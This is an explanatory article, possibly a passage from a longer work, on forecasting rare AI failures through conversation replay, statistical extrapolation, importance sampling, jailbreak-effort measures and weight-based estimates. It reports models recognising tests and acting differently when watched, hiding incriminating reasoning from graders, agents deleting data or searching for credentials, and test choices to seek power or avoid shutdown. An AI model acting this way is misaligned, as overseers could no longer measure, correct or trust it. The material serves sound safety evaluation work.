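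The original conversation also helps less when the new agent acts differently from the old one. If the retailer's old model looked up an order and its new one opens the accounts database instead, there is no real response to copy. Unfortunately, these are the cases where a developer most needs a realistic response.

OpenAI has used the method to forecast serious misbehaviour by agents used inside the company. It counts an action, such as deleting cloud data without asking, as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object. Based on the simulation, OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do such things more often than GPT-5.5. When employees began using Sol, OpenAI monitored its behaviour and found an increase of similar size. This is one of the few forecasts for agents that OpenAI has compared with real use, though some of the replayed tasks came from employees'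 use of an earlier version of Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison, which replayed 54,218 tasks through both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a gap so large that chance would very rarely produce it. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

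### Models that recognise a test

Forecasts based on tests rely on the model behaving the same way in use, but it may not if it can detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model makes 100 forbidden refunds per 100,000 replies in conversations it classifies as real, and 10 in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99 per cent of the test conversations, the test will give a rate of about 11, and the retailer will see about nine times as many. Adding test conversations would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests.

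Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a fresh copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether it was real or a test. One grader searched the model's chain of thought for statements that its alignment was being tested. Another looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
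|---|---|---|---|
| Model says "test" when asked | 5.38% | About 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real ones | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real ones | 0.84–76% |

The model usually identified conventional tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was usually trying out the model or wanted help with homework. A replayed conversation begins with a real person's words, so it has few of the usual signs of a test. The model should be as suspicious in the simulation as it is in use, even if that means it is sometimes suspicious.

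The first row shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it had noticed while doing the task. The model identified ordinary maths and programming tests almost every time, yet the grader found no mention of an alignment test in the model's reasoning on them. In alignment tests, the model mentioned being tested more often and also seemed to act on it more often.

Replaying an agent's work can introduce new clues that the setting is simulated. One reply in a forum discussion of the method with Williams and colleagues suggests that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it. Both happen in real work, but a poor simulation could make them more common.

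The advantage of replay may also be shrinking as models improve. In the simulation of GPT-6 Astra, 9.6 per cent of runs showed evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work. OpenAI repeated its comparison using only tasks in which neither model had shown evaluation awareness, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra therefore didn't behave better only when it said it was being tested, but it may have recognised other tests without writing that down.

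Evaluation awareness was much more common in conventional tests of Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41 to 51 per cent of its samples, depending on how much reasoning Astra used. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in only three days of testing were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### Public conversations as a substitute

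Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to let researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. When WildChat was used to predict which of two models would misbehave less in some category, the prediction was right 63.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but not to choose confidently between two similar models.

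Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying old WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its real-world rate, even though no model in WildChat had behaved that way. A replay can therefore expose a new failure if the old conversations include the kind of request that triggers it, in this case presumably a question involving arithmetic.

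WildChat worked badly for six categories related to tools and longer tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Its conversations have little in common with hours of work by a coding agent. About two thirds have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contain only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought either. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can't detect from a confident answer alone.

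They also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations through 15 models from four companies and ranked the models by how often GPT-5.4 Thinking found something misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Petri tests for severe misbehaviour such as deception and resisting oversight, so the agreement might mean that everyday chats reveal a model's more dangerous tendencies. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that common faults, such as poor instruction-following, dominate both rankings. They couldn't compare the other companies' models with real use, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models.

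The retailer is in a better position than most outsiders because it has its own customers' chats. It could replay 100,000 of them through each model it is considering, with a simulated refund tool so that no money moves. If a model makes forbidden refunds at an average rate of 3 per 100,000 chats, the retailer has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

### Graders, new uses and rare failures

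Both the forecast and the outcome are counts of what a grader flagged. A grader that misses half of all invented delivery dates will do so both before and after release, so the forecast may look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. Agreement between the two counts therefore shows that the simulation resembles real use, but not that either count is right. For rare behaviours, false alarms are a bigger worry. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a grader that also wrongly flags 20 honest replies will triple its apparent rate.

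The simulation's grader also depends on the model's chain of thought being honest and readable, because it judges misalignment from that reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. Some of Astra's apparent improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the grader no longer detects. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's other tests also favour Astra, and several of them score what the model does rather than what it writes.

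Old conversations can't contain requests that people make only once a new model is available. If the retailer's next model can issue gift cards, no past customer will have asked the old one for a gift card, let alone tried to trick it into issuing one. Better models also attract harder tasks. Williams and colleagues tested the method on a series of similar models and warn that their results don't show the method would work if models' abilities changed suddenly.

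Replaying conversations also can't reliably measure rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, which is one of several ways to study events too rare for ordinary sampling.

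Deliberate attacks are even harder to forecast by replay. People designed the jailbreaks in old conversations for the old model. An attacker would adjust their next message after reading the new model's reply, but the simulation stops after that reply.

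## Estimating rare failures and jailbreaks from small tests

A model can pass a test without a single failure and still have a surprisingly high failure rate. Suppose the retailer tests a new model on 1,000 conversations and sees no forbidden refund. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the retailer can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3 per cent. On a service that answers a billion queries, that rate would mean 3 million failures.

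By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million failure-free trials.

An upper limit on the failure rate also may not show which of two models fails less often. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after extra training in secure programming. The model fails if it compares two secret codes in a way that could leak information through the running time. Two thousand samples from each version usually contained no failures, so both failure rates were probably below 0.15 per cent, but this didn't show whether the extra training had helped. Finding out took a few hundred thousand samples.

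Measuring a rare rate precisely takes even more samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples. A sample of that size contains about 100 failures, and chance typically moves the count by about 10. Few developers can generate and grade that many answers for every behaviour they worry about, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test.

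### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test that tries each query once will almost always miss the difference between a query that never produces a harmful answer and one that does so once in 1,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a freshly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour being tested. The paper then studies how the highest values of p grow as the number of queries increases.

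The riskiest of 1,000 queries is typically about as risky as the top 0.1 per cent of all queries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about as risky as the top 0.001 per cent. So to forecast the riskiest of 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000, we have to estimate a part of the distribution's rare, extreme tail that the test didn't reach.

We can't simply extend the trend in p. Suppose that p is 0.001 for the top 1-in-100 query and 0.01 for the top 1-in-1,000 query. If p kept growing tenfold at each step, it would reach 1 at 1 in 100,000 and an impossible 10 at 1 in a million. Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

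ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score, and every possible score corresponds to a p between 0 and 1. They then assume that the highest scores follow a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. One query in n exceeds the score ψ(n), so S is 1/n at that score. Substituting this into the line gives

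ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed, which doesn't follow from the line before it. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, calculate ψ(n) for a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

In our example, −log p falls by a factor of 1.5 between the two measured points, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the trend follows a straight line, −log p falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in n.

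| Query | −log p | Score ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.05 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.26 |

The forecast is therefore that some query will fail 13 per cent of the time, although the worst query in the test failed only 1 per cent of the time. But the forecast is sensitive to the measurements. Changing the second measured value from 0.01 to 0.02 would raise the forecast at 1 in 100,000 to 0.29, and changing it to 0.005 would lower the forecast to 0.04.

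The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in samples. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, and Jones and colleagues named their Gumbel-tail method after it. Far out in its tail, the share of values above a given level shrinks exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line.

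The researchers use an analogy with scaling laws to explain why elicitation probabilities should have this shape rather than one of the other two. The logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of its training computation rises, and picking the worst of a growing number of queries is also a kind of optimisation. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the method works.

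### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold. In the example above, the line implies that about one query in 47 million has a p above 0.5. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries leads to the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

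aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

The main experiment tested whether models would give out dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A model without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation, so the researchers chose one harmful sentence per substance and calculated the probability that the tested model would write exactly that sentence. This takes only one forward pass, because a transformer computes the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished text at once. The calculation understates the real risk because it ignores every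 other wording of the same information.

The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with more queries, in most cases 10,000 to 90,000. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts the average forecasting errors into factors.

| Quantity | Average error of the Gumbel-tail method | Average error of the log-normal baseline |
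|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

Much of the average error, a factor of 47, comes from a few very large misses. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the average to be so high, the other 28 per cent must typically have missed by a factor of more than 1,000. The average error fell with larger tests, from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

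The two methods also tend to err in opposite directions. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34 per cent of cases and the log-normal method in 72 per cent. Underestimates give developers false reassurance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that overestimates can also create false alarms and direct auditors to the wrong problems.

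Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller but more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key piece of information in any wording. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The probabilities here were much larger than those of exact sentences, which leaves less room for huge errors. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's p would exceed 0.5 in 75 per cent of cases.

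In another experiment, which involved no attackers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those that turn a model into a sales or medical assistant. It also wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option was for the model to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The same model then answered these questions under the different instructions. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025), a summary for general readers, presents this as an error 2.5 times lower. But a developer most needs a forecast when no instructions in the test have yet made the bad choice the more likely one. In those cases the advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the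 baseline.

No forecast in the study covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would require running the large test the method is meant to replace.

Measuring p also takes many samples when the behaviour has no fixed wording. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 answers, which would be enough to try 100,000 different queries once each. A query with no failures in 100 samples has a measured p of zero, so it can't be given a score. When fewer than ten queries about a substance had produced a failure, the researchers had to raise the number of samples per query to 500.

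### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling makes small probabilities cheaper to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for the alteration by giving each answer a weight:

estimate of p = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

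Here k is the number of answers, and Σ sums over all of them. h(xᵢ) is 1 if the grader judges answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability that the real model would write that answer, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered version would.

Suppose the real model answers some query harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the altered version does so once in ten. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful. If the altered version is 1,000 times more likely than the real model to give each of these answers, each counts as 0.001 of a failure. Together they add up to 0.05 of a failure, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. If the researchers sampled 500 answers from the real model instead, they would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones.

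The altered version has to fail in the same ways as the real model. Suppose half of the real model's harmful answers are of a kind that the altered version writes only once in a million tries. A sample of 500 of its answers would almost certainly contain none of that kind, and the estimate would usually be about half the true rate. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the altered version with the real model, using a tenth of the queries to choose the blend that gives the most stable estimates.

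Their estimates match those from direct sampling but require 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction is greatest for the rarest behaviours, but estimates for those behaviours are also the hardest to check. The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per query and left out queries for which direct sampling found no failure. Some of their published estimates are far below one in a million, and 10,000 samples are too few to confirm them.

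The researchers gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. They compared a single answer, in which the model always chose the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
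| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when tested on one answer per request, but a clear gap appears when each request is repeated.

Grader mistakes could inflate the last column. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63 per cent of requests at least once in 10,000 tries. The false-alarm rate for Olmo-3-7B can't have been that high, since the grader flagged only 17.9 per cent of its requests. The other models' answers may have been easier to misjudge, so some of their increase could be false alarms.

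An estimate for a single query is also a poor guide to the same request worded slightly differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. For one request, they estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million, but at 19 per cent for one of the rewordings.

Estimates for many queries are more useful. If 1 per cent of queries exceed some level of p, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The researchers used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict how likely the riskiest of the remaining requests was to exceed various levels of p, and the predictions were close. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the remaining requests were variants of ones they had already measured. Real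 customers would make requests that weren't variants of any in the test.

Reichherzer and colleagues combine reweighting with extrapolation. Their method, ALE, uses a model from before and after safety training to create a series of models in which the failure that training suppressed becomes steadily more common. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate follows a nearly straight line. The researchers measure the rate at one point where failures are common and extend the line down to the real model. In the secure-programming example, 1,024 samples at one such point contained 124 failures. The researchers estimate the slope from the same samples, using the models' probabilities for each failing answer to calculate how quickly that answer becomes rarer along the line.

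Of 41 ALE estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 graded samples, plus some ungraded ones. Reweighting alone was more accurate when the failure was a short expression with only one way to go wrong. It was sometimes far off on longer pieces of code, which can go wrong in several ways, because the altered model didn't reproduce every kind of failure. Extending the line avoided those large errors.

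ALE and the method from Angell and colleagues both require access to the model's internals, so a developer can use them but a customer of a closed model can't. Both methods also require a failure that a grader can recognise. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that the grader misses, and reweighting can't correct for those.

### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

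Importance sampling can also concentrate on the inputs most likely to cause failures, without altering the model. Kim and colleagues tested this on primary-school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They found that failures clustered in a few versions. For example, one problem asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. The blue fraction was 2/7 in 82 per cent of the failures by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. In one of these failures, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

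The researchers start by choosing every value equally often. They record which values occur in the failures, choose those values more often in the next round, and repeat. At the end, they weight each failure by how often its values would occur under equal choice, divided by how often they occurred in the test. If the fraction 2/7 would appear in 5 per cent of problems under equal choice but appears in 50 per cent of the test problems, each failure with that fraction counts as a tenth of a failure.

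In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, this took 156 times fewer samples than choosing at random. On another problem, with a Qwen model, it took 3.7 times fewer samples when the model's answer was the majority of 4 attempts, and 16 times fewer with 16 attempts. Majority voting removes most random errors, leaving the systematic failures that the method is good at finding. The results also distinguished between models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025 per cent of the time and the Qwen model 0.061 per cent, although both scored above 99.9 per cent.

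"Five nines" in the paper's title means 99.999 per cent reliability, but the failure rates it measured were mostly between 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. The method can't concentrate its search until it has found at least one failure, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to find within their budget. They also knew exactly how often each value should occur. The retailer knows these frequencies for the parts of a request that its records contain, such as order values and return dates, so it could use the method to check whether refund errors cluster on particular amounts. But it has no list of all the ways a customer might phrase a complaint.

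### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation, a technique from structural engineering, replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use it to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long answer, which wastes computing power. The chance of the rare event F is

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ₋₁)

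The events F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly severe, and each includes the next. P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ among cases where F₁ occurs.

One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning, would give an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The software first sent 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. It then made small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping a change only if the new answer also reached 878 tokens. The longest tenth of answers to the resulting prompts had at least 1,719 tokens, and the next round raised the threshold to 8,118. In the last round, about a third of the answers reached 20,000. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 prompts in total. Sending 3,700 random prompts instead would have produced about one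 such answer, too few for a useful estimate.

Outsiders can use this method because it only requires sending prompts and reading answers. However, the failure must come in degrees. The retailer could treat promised refunds of 20, 50 and 100 pounds as stages on the way to a forbidden refund, but leaking a customer's address may have no intermediate stages to measure.

The result applies only to artificial prompts that are nothing like customers' messages, so it is not a failure rate in use. The software builds each prompt, a string of about 40 tokens, from random numbers and a second language model's numerical representation of its vocabulary. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Replacing the second model changes the prompts and can change the estimate by a factor of up to 100. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated chance of an over-long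 answer was 55 per cent with one set of prompts and 0.9 per cent with another.

Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. Their method is better suited to comparing models on the same prompts. On one shared set of prompts, the chance of an over-long answer ranged from 0.13 per cent to 100 per cent across ten open models. They checked four of their estimates, all for events common enough to sample directly, and found good agreement with direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

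### Attackers choose their queries

Random sampling can estimate how a model behaves on queries from a known distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that test and later queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adjust their queries to the model's replies, although real attackers do.

Suppose the retailer correctly forecasts that one message in 47 million will get a forbidden refund more than half the time. At a million messages a year, it would expect to wait decades for the first such message. But a fraudster who keeps refining whatever comes closest to working might find one in an afternoon. The forecast covers only ordinary customers, so sampling more of their messages would make it more precise without helping the retailer anticipate this loss.

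A developer can instead search for attacks, a practice known as red-teaming. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can mislead, either by finding failures so rare that they would never arise in ordinary use or by missing a serious attack because the developer looked in the wrong places.

Forecasts can still help a developer plan the search. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues could use a fixed budget for either many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. They used small samples from both to forecast which option would find the query with the highest p. The forecast was right 63 per cent of the time, while always picking the option that won more often would have been right 54 per cent of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 per cent of the time.

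A successful search shows that a jailbreak exists, but the theorem by Wolf and colleagues already gives some reason to expect that. A developer with limited resources would learn more by measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes, because that affects how many people will succeed and how soon.

### Expert time as a forecast

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures this effort in hours of expert work. Its specialists try to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they had succeeded against every system they had tested. The time they needed varied widely. The table combines figures from the report and from a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

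| Comparison | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Different requests to the same model | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |

The first row shows an increase of about fortyfold for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found much less progress elsewhere, as the last row suggests. The retailer should therefore not take a supplier's strong results on biological weapons as evidence that the model will resist refund fraud. It would need a separate test in which skilled testers try to get a forbidden refund and record how long it takes.

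Greater ability doesn't reliably make a new model harder to jailbreak either. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in these scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). In AISI's view, resistance depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. Knowing which defences the company plans to add would therefore help predict resistance more than a scaling law that forecasts test scores from computing power, which would be of little use.

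The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model is a rougher measure than a failure rate. It depends on who is trying, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. A jailbroken model may also give wrong or unusable answers, so a short time doesn't necessarily mean a serious danger. But even seven hours is little protection if the expert then publishes the attack and others can copy it. Researchers could test how well expert time predicts real attacks by recording it before each release and comparing it with how long the released model goes without being jailbroken.

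The measure can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model that took an expert seven hours to break in 2025 may take much less human time with such tools, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement as attackers' tools improve.

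## Predicting behaviour from weights and activations

Most sampling methods need at least one failure or near-failure, but a developer may also worry about failures that no test has triggered. For example, the retailer's model might approve any refund when a message contains one odd product code that no tester has typed. The cause would lie in the model's weights, which stay the same for every customer. For each message, the model's layers use the weights to compute numbers called activations. A developer can read both the weights and the activations, so in principle it could work out how the model would respond to messages nobody has sent.

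### Calculating a probability without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to calculate the probability of a failure from a model's weights. A proof would be ideal, but it is usually too hard to prove something about every input. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a weaker kind of argument. If we know of no connection between two events, we treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. If someone later points out a connection, we revise the estimate.

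An example circuit has three random input bits, a, b and c. One gate outputs 1 if a or b is 1, and a second outputs 1 if b or c is 1. Each of these gates outputs 1 with probability 3/4. A third gate outputs 1 if a and c differ, which happens with probability 1/2. One AND gate combines the first and third gates, and another combines the second and third. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one AND gate outputs 1.

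If we treat all the gates as independent, each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The chance that exactly one of the two outputs 1 is then 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47 per cent. The true figure is 25 per cent. The estimate is too high because the AND gates share an input and so tend to output 1 together.

We can correct the estimate by noticing that when a and c differ, one of them is 1. Both AND gates then output 1 if b is 1, but only one does if b is 0. The circuit therefore outputs 1 only when a and c differ and b is 0, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2. Christiano and colleagues give an example with the same estimate and the same true value.

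Such estimates can assign high confidence to false claims. The reasoning that predicts infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, also predicts infinitely many pairs one apart, unless it accounts for the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The researchers also lacked a general method for combining arguments, and their best attempt sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

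*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) seeks a heuristic estimator, a program like a proof checker except that it always gives a best guess based on the arguments so far. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Without any arguments, the estimator assumes an average of 4.5 for each digit, so its estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and once all twenty digits have been proved, it equals the true sum, 78.

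### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether activations help to estimate the probability of rare events in real transformers. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, which always chose the most likely next token. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code. Each method had to estimate how often a model would output a particular token whose true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs for each kind of input, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

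Two of the methods used importance sampling to concentrate on inputs likely to produce the token. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated to the rare event. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into a part along a direction that leads to the target token and a remainder. QLD treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The retailer could similarly pair every order value in its records with every return date, but the result would be realistic only if order values and return dates were unrelated.

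Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the simpler extrapolation. However, importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, and that may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They suggest that methods like QLD might also help with a model that behaves well until its input indicates that it has been deployed.

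The ranking also depended on the scoring. Many estimates were exactly zero, which made the score infinite, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which no one would have in practice. In 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the test with a score that allows estimates of zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate them.

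The same paper introduced a method that works in stages, like subset simulation, but changes activations instead of prompts. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The new method relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and some of its worst underestimates occurred where that distribution poorly matched the real one.

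These tests are much simpler than predicting whether a model will promise a forbidden refund. The researchers drew each input token independently, whereas the words in a real message depend on one another. The event they predicted was the model producing a single token, which a developer could block. A refund promise can be worded in many ways and may come after several turns of conversation.

### Random networks and trained ones

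ARC's next result concerned simpler networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which resemble the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) gave MLPs random weights and estimated each network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it.

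The method starts with a description of the inputs' distribution and calculates how each layer changes it. A basic description gives the average of each activation and how pairs of activations vary together. More detailed descriptions also cover groups of three or four. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth, the best version of the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the required accuracy is high enough.

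In experiments on networks with 256 units per layer, sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much computation to match the best versions of the method with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, most of which is taken up by minor operations in the researchers' current software.

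The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events well. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. That many samples would usually include no such events.

A random network is a favourable case, because its activations have few connections beyond those the method tracks. Training selects weights that work together, so a trained network may have many connections like the shared input in the circuit. Wu and colleagues expect that trained networks will require splitting the weights into a structured part and a random part, probably with the help of training records. Their theorem also doesn't cover a language model's attention, dozens of layers or text input. Developers can't yet use the method to forecast how a language model will behave.

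### Proofs based on a model's mechanism

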